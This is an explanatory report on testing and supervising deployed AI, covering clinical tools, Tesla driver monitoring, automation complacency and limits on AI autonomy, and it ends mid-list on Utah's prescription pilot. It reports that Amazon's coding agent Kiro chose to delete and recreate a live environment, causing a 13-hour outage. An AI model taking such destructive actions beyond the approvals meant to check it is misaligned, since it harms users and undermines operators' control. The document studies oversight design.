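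For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that local conditions affected both the software's performance and the nurses' work. Nurses took some photographs that were not clear enough, and the software rejected many of them. The earlier test could not have revealed this problem because it had left such images out. Rejecting an unclear photograph is safer than giving a wrong result, but it can mean another trip for a patient whose eyes are healthy.

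Google published these findings and argued in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that developers should study how clinics deliver care, because software can hinder it by accident. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a study of 7,651 patients that Google's researchers ran between December 2018 and March 2020, in which the software gave results on the spot. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The software was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease. This time the researchers counted an unusable image as a reason to refer the patient, so the results included rejected images.

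### Epic's sepsis model

Epic sells the electronic record systems that many US hospitals use. It added a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

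Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, and measured how often it gave the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The model was right 63 percent of the time, while Epic's information sheet listed at least 76 percent, Healthcare Innovation reported. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

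Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was not the one that matters to patients. Billing codes record what a hospital charged for, so they are a poor guide to when someone fell ill.

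The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47 to 83 percent on the same measure across several outside tests, so in at least one test the model did worse than guessing. A hospital therefore could not rely on results from other hospitals.

Epic released a second version in November 2022 that addresses two of the main criticisms. It trains on each hospital's own patients and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In February 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported scores of 82 to 92 percent across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Its performance still varied widely between institutions, and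 few of its alerts were correct, so staff faced many false alarms. The researchers advised hospitals to test the new version locally before relying on it.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, were more careful with a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of Penda's patients. As an officer types notes, AI Consult sends them to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal but makes every decision.

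Penda had already audited 100 cases from an earlier version and found no harmful advice. Finding none in a sample of that size only ruled out a rate of harmful cases above about 3 percent. Staff then tested the new version extensively before Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, recording its alerts without showing them.

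*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without a tool called AI Consult. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, avoiding about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

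The tool helped less at first. Penda watched officers work and found that alerts arrived too slowly when many of them used the tool at once. Officers also often left red alerts unresolved. At the start, visits ended with a red alert almost as often among officers who could see the alerts as among those in shadow mode, who could not. Penda made the software faster, and experienced colleagues coached the officers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

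OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the visits. Those physicians judged written notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. They often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error. After eight days, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 percent of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

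A later trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured health more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result slightly favoured the tool but could still have been due to chance.

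Officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. One of them told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but rated about 4 percent of 1,000 sampled red-alert outputs as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. According to the researchers, detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

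The two studies give good evidence that AI Consult helps officers make and record better decisions. They do not establish that patients recover more often, and they provide little evidence about chatbots that advise patients directly, because the model in these studies advised trained officers.

### The order of tests

Language models can do more than older medical software, but *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that evaluating them often comes back to familiar questions, such as what counts as the right answer and whether the study is large enough. A developer can start with tests that put nobody at risk and involve patients only after those go well:

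| Test | What the developer does | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Puts written cases to the model in several wordings and answer formats | Gaps in knowledge, and advice that changes with the wording | What real people leave out |
| Retrospective data | Runs the system on past records, including incomplete ones | Poor results for local patients, as with Epic's first model | Cases that the records exclude, such as Google's unclear images |
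| Silent running | Runs the system on live cases without showing anyone the output | Missing data, delays and too many alerts | How people respond to the output |
| Supervised use | Lets a small group use the system while clinicians check its output | Ignored alerts, confusing screens and disrupted work | Rare harms, and whether patients do better than without it |
| Controlled trial | Randomly assigns people to have the system or usual care | Whether the system improves decisions or health | Very rare harms, and changes in later versions |

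The team could test the triage assistant retrospectively on old transcripts from the insurer's nurse phone line. During silent running, the assistant would process live calls and record its advice, which the team would compare with what the nurses said. But callers would still be talking to a nurse, who asks good questions, so before the pilot the team should also run a test like that of Bean and colleagues, in which ordinary people act out scenarios with the assistant and then say what they would do.

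In the controlled trial that follows the pilot, the team could randomly offer callers either the assistant or the usual phone line, then find out where they sought care and how they were two weeks later. The team would also need to follow up by phone with people who did not seek care, or it would miss anyone who was wrongly reassured.

A trial can be short, and a company can act on its own results without waiting for a journal. This matters because developers may object that a model will be out of date before a trial is finished. AI Consult still used GPT-4o when the second trial began, and the results appeared more than a year later, but the trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks. When the pilot reveals a new kind of mistake, the team can also add it to the written cases, which the next version has to handle before it is used with patients.

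## Relying on a person to catch the system's errors

Even a well-tested system makes some errors, and software companies often deal with them by keeping a person responsible for the result. Tesla tells its drivers to watch the road, and AI Consult leaves every decision to the clinical officer. This is inexpensive and works well for a writing tool, whose user reads every word anyway. It works less well as a system improves, because a person who keeps finding nothing wrong pays less attention. This is called automation complacency, and the NTSB cited it in the Tempe crash.

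### Why people miss rare errors

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught about 33 percent of them when its reliability was constant and about 82 percent when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges did much better, so complacency depends on workload as well as trust.

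People are more likely to miss an item when it is rare, even without automation. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did.

A person who is watching the road can still miss the system's errors. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 76 people in cars that drove themselves very reliably around a test track. The researchers explained the system's limits and reminded drivers to supervise. After about 30 minutes, the car headed for an obstacle and did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

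When a system improves but its supervisor becomes less attentive, the two together may be safer or more dangerous than before. Suppose a system errs in one case in 100 and its supervisor catches 95 percent of the errors, so five get through in 10,000 cases. If the developer halves the error rate but the supervisor's catch rate falls to 80 percent, ten get through. If the developer instead cuts the error rate to one in 10,000, only one gets through even if the supervisor catches nothing. The dangerous period is when a system is reliable enough that people stop watching it closely but still makes too many errors to run unsupervised.

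### How Tesla checked drivers' attention

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. For years, it judged whether drivers were paying attention mainly by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. In a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, a car on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck. According to Fortune (2019), the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the system had given the driver "far too much leeway" to look elsewhere. The NTSB considered steering force a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The board asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. Five replied and Tesla did not, according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla’s ‘Completely Inadequate’ Tech*. In 2018,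 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, dismissed eye tracking as ineffective.

In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and hit a highway barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver, who was probably distracted by a phone game and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring also "facilitated the driver's complacency", according to the report.

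Tesla began using a camera inside the car to detect driver inattention in 2021, according to *Tesla Admits Driver Monitoring Change Was Never Documented*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor. That August, NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles.

### NHTSA's findings and the recall

The agency reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 that were relevant to its question. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of the 211 were fatal.

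NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data. In the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so passing the checks did not show that a driver was ready to act.

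These numbers cover only crashes, not the times when a driver noticed a problem and took over, so they can't be used to calculate how often supervision fails. The failures did follow a pattern, which NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) attributes to a "weak driver engagement system" combined with a system that did a lot of the driving. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

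Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. It sent them a software update that:

- enlarged the alerts on some models
- checked attention more strictly just after the driver switched Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
- suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- offered a new setting to make it more obvious when Autopilot's steering had switched off.

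Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, of the same types as before. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. The new setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA could not tell from the number of crashes alone whether the crash rate had fallen, so it asked Tesla for mileage data.

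By the end of 2025, the update had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla's ability to update cars remotely was an advantage, since few mechanical recalls could reach 99 percent of vehicles. But the completion rate doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also works on city streets and does not require hands on the wheel. Tesla moved it towards camera-based attention checks, then relaxed them in May 2025, as Not Tesla App's *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9* reports. The site welcomed the change, arguing that strict alerts led people to switch the system off for a small task and back on moments later, which was less safe. Companies do have to consider this, because people find ways around alerts that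 annoy them.

In December 2025 someone asked Musk whether the latest version allowed texting while driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," Electrek reported. But Tesla tells drivers in its Model Y manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features, as Fortune (2025) pointed out.

By mid-2026, the strictness of the checks depended on the driving style the owner selected. *Issue 412* of tesletter, a newsletter for Tesla owners, describes quick warnings in the fast "Mad Max" mode and long periods of phone use without a warning in "Standard". In an informal test in Standard mode, Teslarati scrolled on a phone for about 80 seconds with no alert, long enough for a car at 65 miles per hour to travel about 1.4 miles.

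NHTSA has two open investigations that bear on whether drivers can supervise the system. One concerns fog, glare and dust, which can blind the cameras that Full Self-Driving relies on. The agency upgraded it in March 2026 to cover 3.2 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more for analysis. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system gave no warning that its cameras were impaired, or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In July, NHTSA wrote to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. It also demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun removing radar from its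 driver assistance in 2021.

The other investigation began in October 2025 and concerns cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. EVMagz reported that the number of incidents later rose to 80. Some cars stopped properly at a red light and then drove into the intersection. A driver who has just watched the car stop has little reason to expect it to move before the light changes, and NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because it had 8,313 records left to check by hand, according to a document NHTSA published.

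Both investigations were still open in September, when *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) listed them along with a third, into crash reports filed late. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described new federal records of fatal crashes in which one of the two systems was reported as engaged. Because the records are redacted, the public cannot judge what part the software or the driver played. Such reports can overstate or understate the software's role. After a Tesla crashed into a Texas house and killed a woman in June 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests the software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

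### Tesla's defence

Tesla told Consumer Reports that Autopilot repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and locks out those who ignore the warnings. It also said its data showed that drivers using the system were safer than those without it. If so, the software may prevent more crashes than complacency causes, and a regulator that made the system irritating enough for people to abandon it would cause more deaths.

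The argument is serious, but Tesla's published figures are too weak to settle it. In addition to the problems with comparing Teslas to older cars, there is a dispute over which crashes Tesla counts, which two US senators raised in June 2026. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The shorter period could leave out a crash in which the driver took over from a dangerous manoeuvre six seconds before impact and failed to recover. Tesla also relies on automatic reports from its cars, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them.

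Even convincing evidence that supervised driving is safer on average than ordinary driving would not justify weak monitoring, because better supervision should make it safer still. The useful comparison is between Teslas with stricter and looser attention checks. Tesla has changed those checks several times, so it should have the data.

### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025, a Florida jury considered the driver's share of the blame for a 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

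Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's braking. McGee accepted fault but testified that he had trusted the car to brake for an obstacle. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored drivers poorly and had oversold the system.

The jury assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Under this approach, a driver's negligence reduces the maker's share but doesn't eliminate it, because a maker can be responsible for a design that makes the negligence more likely or more harmful. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, based on the amounts in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth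 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in August 2026. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla's lawyers had told the trial court that carmakers cannot be responsible for reckless drivers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, argues that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed, or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. That would reduce them to about $128 million.

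Whatever the appeals court decides, a company cannot assume that naming a person as responsible shifts all the liability to them. Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, warned in IEEE Spectrum that regulators should be wary when carmakers blame people for misusing their AI.

### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Doctors have more training than most drivers and often more time, but they also follow wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82 to 46 percent.

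In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 US hospital clinicians on written cases of breathing failure. The clinicians were 73 percent accurate without AI and about 76 percent accurate with a good model. With a model the researchers had deliberately biased, their accuracy fell to about 62 percent. An explanation is useful only if the clinician can tell from it that the model is wrong, and showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly improve their accuracy.

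Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for those who received correct advice throughout. Part of this gap comes from the first group missing out on good advice, and the trial had no group working without AI to show how much.

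Clinicians' skills may also decline when they use AI regularly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and differences in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. If the effect is real, using the AI makes doctors less able to catch its errors.

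AI support can still improve clinicians' work. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with about 53,000 women in each group, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 338 cancers found with AI support and 262 without, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. The trial measured how well clinicians and software perform together, which matters most to patients, but developers also need the wrong-advice studies to know how much protection clinicians provide when the software fails.

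A patient using a health chatbot at home is a much weaker check than any of these clinicians. In the UK experiment described earlier, people often failed to pick the right condition from the two or so that a chatbot suggested. Patients at home usually have no second opinion, and they hope for a reassuring answer. A company that says its assistant "supports" medical care should not count the user as a safeguard unless it has tested whether users notice dangerous advice.

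### What makes supervision real

AI developers' policies tend to require human review without defining what counts as adequate review. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a "human in the loop" for certain high-risk uses, meaning a qualified professional who reviews the output before it reaches anyone. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". These rules exclude the worst arrangements and are easy to apply across thousands of products. But a nurse who approves an answer every five seconds might satisfy them, because they set no minimum review time and require no evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

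A company that relies on a person should be able to answer these questions:

| What the person needs | Question for the company | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react | How long does the person have between the first sign of an error and the harm? | In a 2018 crash, Autopilot displayed a warning 0.49 seconds before hitting a stopped fire truck |
| Information to judge by | Can the person tell that the system is wrong or impaired? | Drivers in fog or glare may not have known that the cameras could not see |
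| Authority to refuse | Can the person overrule the system easily and without a penalty? | Autopilot resisted drivers' steering corrections, then switched off |
| A manageable workload | How many outputs does the person check per hour, and what else must they do? | Uber's lone operator in Tempe also had to record the software's mistakes |
| Measured performance | What share of the system's errors does the person catch? | Drivers who crashed had passed Tesla's attention checks |

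In the triage assistant's pilot, a nurse reads all 10,000 conversations a month. At three minutes each, that takes 500 hours, the work of about three full-time nurses. A single nurse would have less than a minute per conversation. At a million conversations a day, the same review would need more than 6,000 nurses on eight-hour shifts, so the company would have to review only some conversations and would need evidence that its method of choosing them picks out the dangerous ones.

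### Testing with known errors

The most direct way to check whether a person catches a system's errors is to insert errors and count how many they catch. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screener soon afterwards that it was a test.

For the triage assistant, the team could take old conversations, make the advice dangerous, and mix the altered conversations into the nurses' normal work. The nurses would know that tests happen but not when. The software would stop any altered answer from reaching a patient. If the nurses caught 48 of 60 inserted errors, their catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 88 percent.

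An outside reviewer should ask four things about such a test:

1. Do the inserted errors resemble the system's real ones? An absurd answer is easy to catch, so the team should use mistakes that earlier versions of the model actually made.
2. Did the test take place during ordinary work, including night shifts and busy periods?
3. How often did the nurses reject good advice? Someone who rejects everything would catch every error.
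4. How common were the inserted errors? At a 1 percent miss rate, the pilot would produce one real missed emergency about every ten months. Sixty tests a month would make errors about 600 times as common, and nurses who expect errors look harder for them. The 80 percent is therefore probably an upper limit on what they would catch without the tests.

This last effect is also a reason to make the testing permanent, because regular test errors give people something to find. The nurses might catch more errors if they also had to record their own judgement of the urgency before seeing the assistant's, although this takes longer.

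Nobody should test whether people catch errors by introducing dangerous ones into a car's driving on a public road or into advice to a real patient. A carmaker can use a simulator or test track, as Victor and colleagues did, preferably with people who have used the system for months. To test lay users, the triage team can ask volunteers to act out a scenario, give some of them wrong advice, record what they say they would do, and then explain the error. If most of those told to stay at home with symptoms of a heart attack accept the advice, the team cannot count on users to catch that mistake.

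## Limiting what an AI system can do on its own

People miss some of a system's errors, so a developer also has to limit the damage those errors can do. One way is to restrict what the system may do without a person's approval. Infrastructure operators have long experience with such limits, because a wrong command in a water plant or power station can injure people within minutes.

### From advice to independent action

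An AI system can have three levels of authority:

| Level | What happens | Triage assistant | Water pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system recommends and a person acts | Suggests an urgency level to a nurse | Suggests a pump speed to the operator |
| Action with approval | The system acts once a person agrees | Books an appointment after the nurse confirms | Changes the speed after the operator confirms |
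| Action alone | The system acts, and a person may check later | Books the appointment itself | Changes the speed itself every few minutes |

A developer should choose the level of autonomy for each action, not for the whole product. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong action could do, whether someone can undo it, and how quickly. The triage assistant could book appointments alone, because a nurse can cancel an unnecessary one. It should not cancel an appointment that a doctor made.

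Because of automation complacency, approval is weak protection for dangerous actions.

### Protection that does not depend on the AI

Safety engineers follow the rule that a protection should not depend on the component whose failure it guards against. Suppose a controller fills a chemical tank and stops when a level sensor shows that the tank is full. If the sensor sticks, the controller keeps pumping, and an alarm that reads the same sensor stays silent. A separate float switch that cuts power to the pump would still work.

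If the controller fails dangerously once every 10 years and the float switch fails one time in 100, the tank overflows about once every 1,000 years. If the switch instead reads the controller's sensor, and a stuck sensor causes half of the controller's failures, the tank overflows about once every 20 years.

An AI system could replace the controller without weakening the float switch, and nobody would have to understand the model to know the pump will stop. Engineers can provide this kind of protection in several ways.

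The simplest limit is a fixed bound on outputs. If a model controls a pump, ordinary code between the two might accept only speeds between 40 and 70 percent, and only small changes each minute. Writing the same limits into the model's instructions is much weaker, because the model could fail to follow them. Fixed bounds cannot stop a command that is within the range but wrong at that moment.

A separate safety system has its own sensors and does one job, such as opening a relief valve when the pressure is too high. Engineers keep it simple so that they can test it far more thoroughly than a learned model.

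Both need a safe state to move the equipment into. The pump's safe state is off. Turning off a ventilator would kill the patient, so its safe state might be a fixed breathing rate and an alarm. The triage assistant could show the emergency number and connect the user to a nurse.

Finally, people have to be able to do the work without the AI. Some hospitals went back to paper during the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Staff forget how to work manually if they never do it, so an operator should schedule regular periods of manual work.

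### Guidance for plants and grids

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, six of them from other countries, applied these ideas to AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It covers the systems that monitor and control physical equipment in places such as dams, factories and water treatment plants.

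CISA advises operators to first check whether an established technology would meet their needs. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. The agency also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

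Operators should set safe bounds and decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. CISA prefers that the plant send data out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the plant's network. In one of its examples, an AI system predicts when equipment will need maintenance. Because the system has read-only access, it cannot switch off a generator even if its prediction is wrong.

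Most of the demands on suppliers come through their customers. CISA tells operators to ask for:

- a contract that describes the product's AI features
- a list of the software components, and information on where the AI models run
- notice if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- the option to run the product without a constant internet connection
- control over when AI features are on or off
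- limits on the use of the operator's data for training.

The guidance is voluntary, but an operator can make these requests binding by writing them into a contract. A company that sells a general-purpose model may find the notice hardest to provide, because it may not know which plants use its model. CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet infrastructure safety standards, and that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary computer systems.

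The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US have also published joint principles for everyone involved in nuclear AI, including developers (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). According to Nuclear Engineering International, the paper covers how to manage an AI system based on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. A supplier would therefore need stronger protection for a system that adjusts a coolant valve than for one that sorts maintenance reports. The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that any future rules would go through each agency's usual process. Existing nuclear safety rules still apply to a plant that installs AI.

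### Google's cooling control

Google has used many of these protections in its data centres, where cooling takes a lot of energy. In 2016 Google and its AI lab DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. The operators learned from the recommendations but found that applying them took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the company then let the AI control the cooling directly.

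Every five minutes, the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different actions would affect energy use. It selects the actions that use the least energy within its safety limits and sends them to the data centre. Google built eight safeguards around this process:

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimate | The AI discards actions that it has low confidence in |
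| Two-layer verification | The AI checks actions against limits that operators set, and the local control system checks them again against its own |
| Continuous monitoring | Google watches for breaches of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | The system moves to a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | The change of control avoids sudden jumps in the cooling |
| Constant communication | The AI in the cloud stays in contact with the equipment |
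| Backup rules | Conventional automation takes over when the AI is off |
| Human override | Operators can take control at any time |

One of these safeguards, the uncertainty estimate, comes from the AI itself, so it may not stop an action that the AI is confidently wrong about. The local check, the backup rules and the override do not rely on the AI's judgement.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some possible savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

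Gamble and Gao report that the system operated safely, but they don't say how often the safeguards had to intervene. Google also had an easier problem than many developers, because its operators could define acceptable temperatures precisely and fall back on conventional automation, and an error was more likely to damage servers than people.

### Outages involving AI coding agents

An AI coding agent can change software and run commands, sometimes with the permissions of the engineer who uses it. In December 2025, an outage hit a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that it lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but the engineer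 involved had broader permissions than usual, according to Gizmodo.

Amazon blames the outage on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

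Both accounts suggest that someone had too much access. A person with that access could have made the same mistake, which is a good reason to give an agent its own, narrower permissions. The two-person rule failed to protect the system because an engineer's permissions could bypass it. It would be safer if the live system blocked every deletion until a second person approved it, no matter who made the request.

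Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted that reference before a meeting about the outages.

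Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. Restricting an AI tool to giving advice is therefore not enough if someone who follows its advice can make large changes unchecked.

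According to Roytburg, CNBC saw an internal note in which a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the extra checks apply to all engineers.

Conventional automation can fail on a larger scale. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also describes a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software. But Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro, its AI coding agent. A company should check what its agents are permitted to do before promoting them this strongly.

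### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether it can safely give an AI system more authority in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules for a company if the relevant regulator agrees. In January 2026 the office announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology start-up whose AI renews prescriptions. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

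In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI may renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a dose. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited the pilot to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The list excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs.

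The original list included butalbital, a sedative that is used for headaches and can cause dependence, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself trigger dangerous rhythms. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle had called the list "very conservative". The trial no longer covers either drug, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The AI has to pass complex cases and conflicting information to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time. Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

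1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
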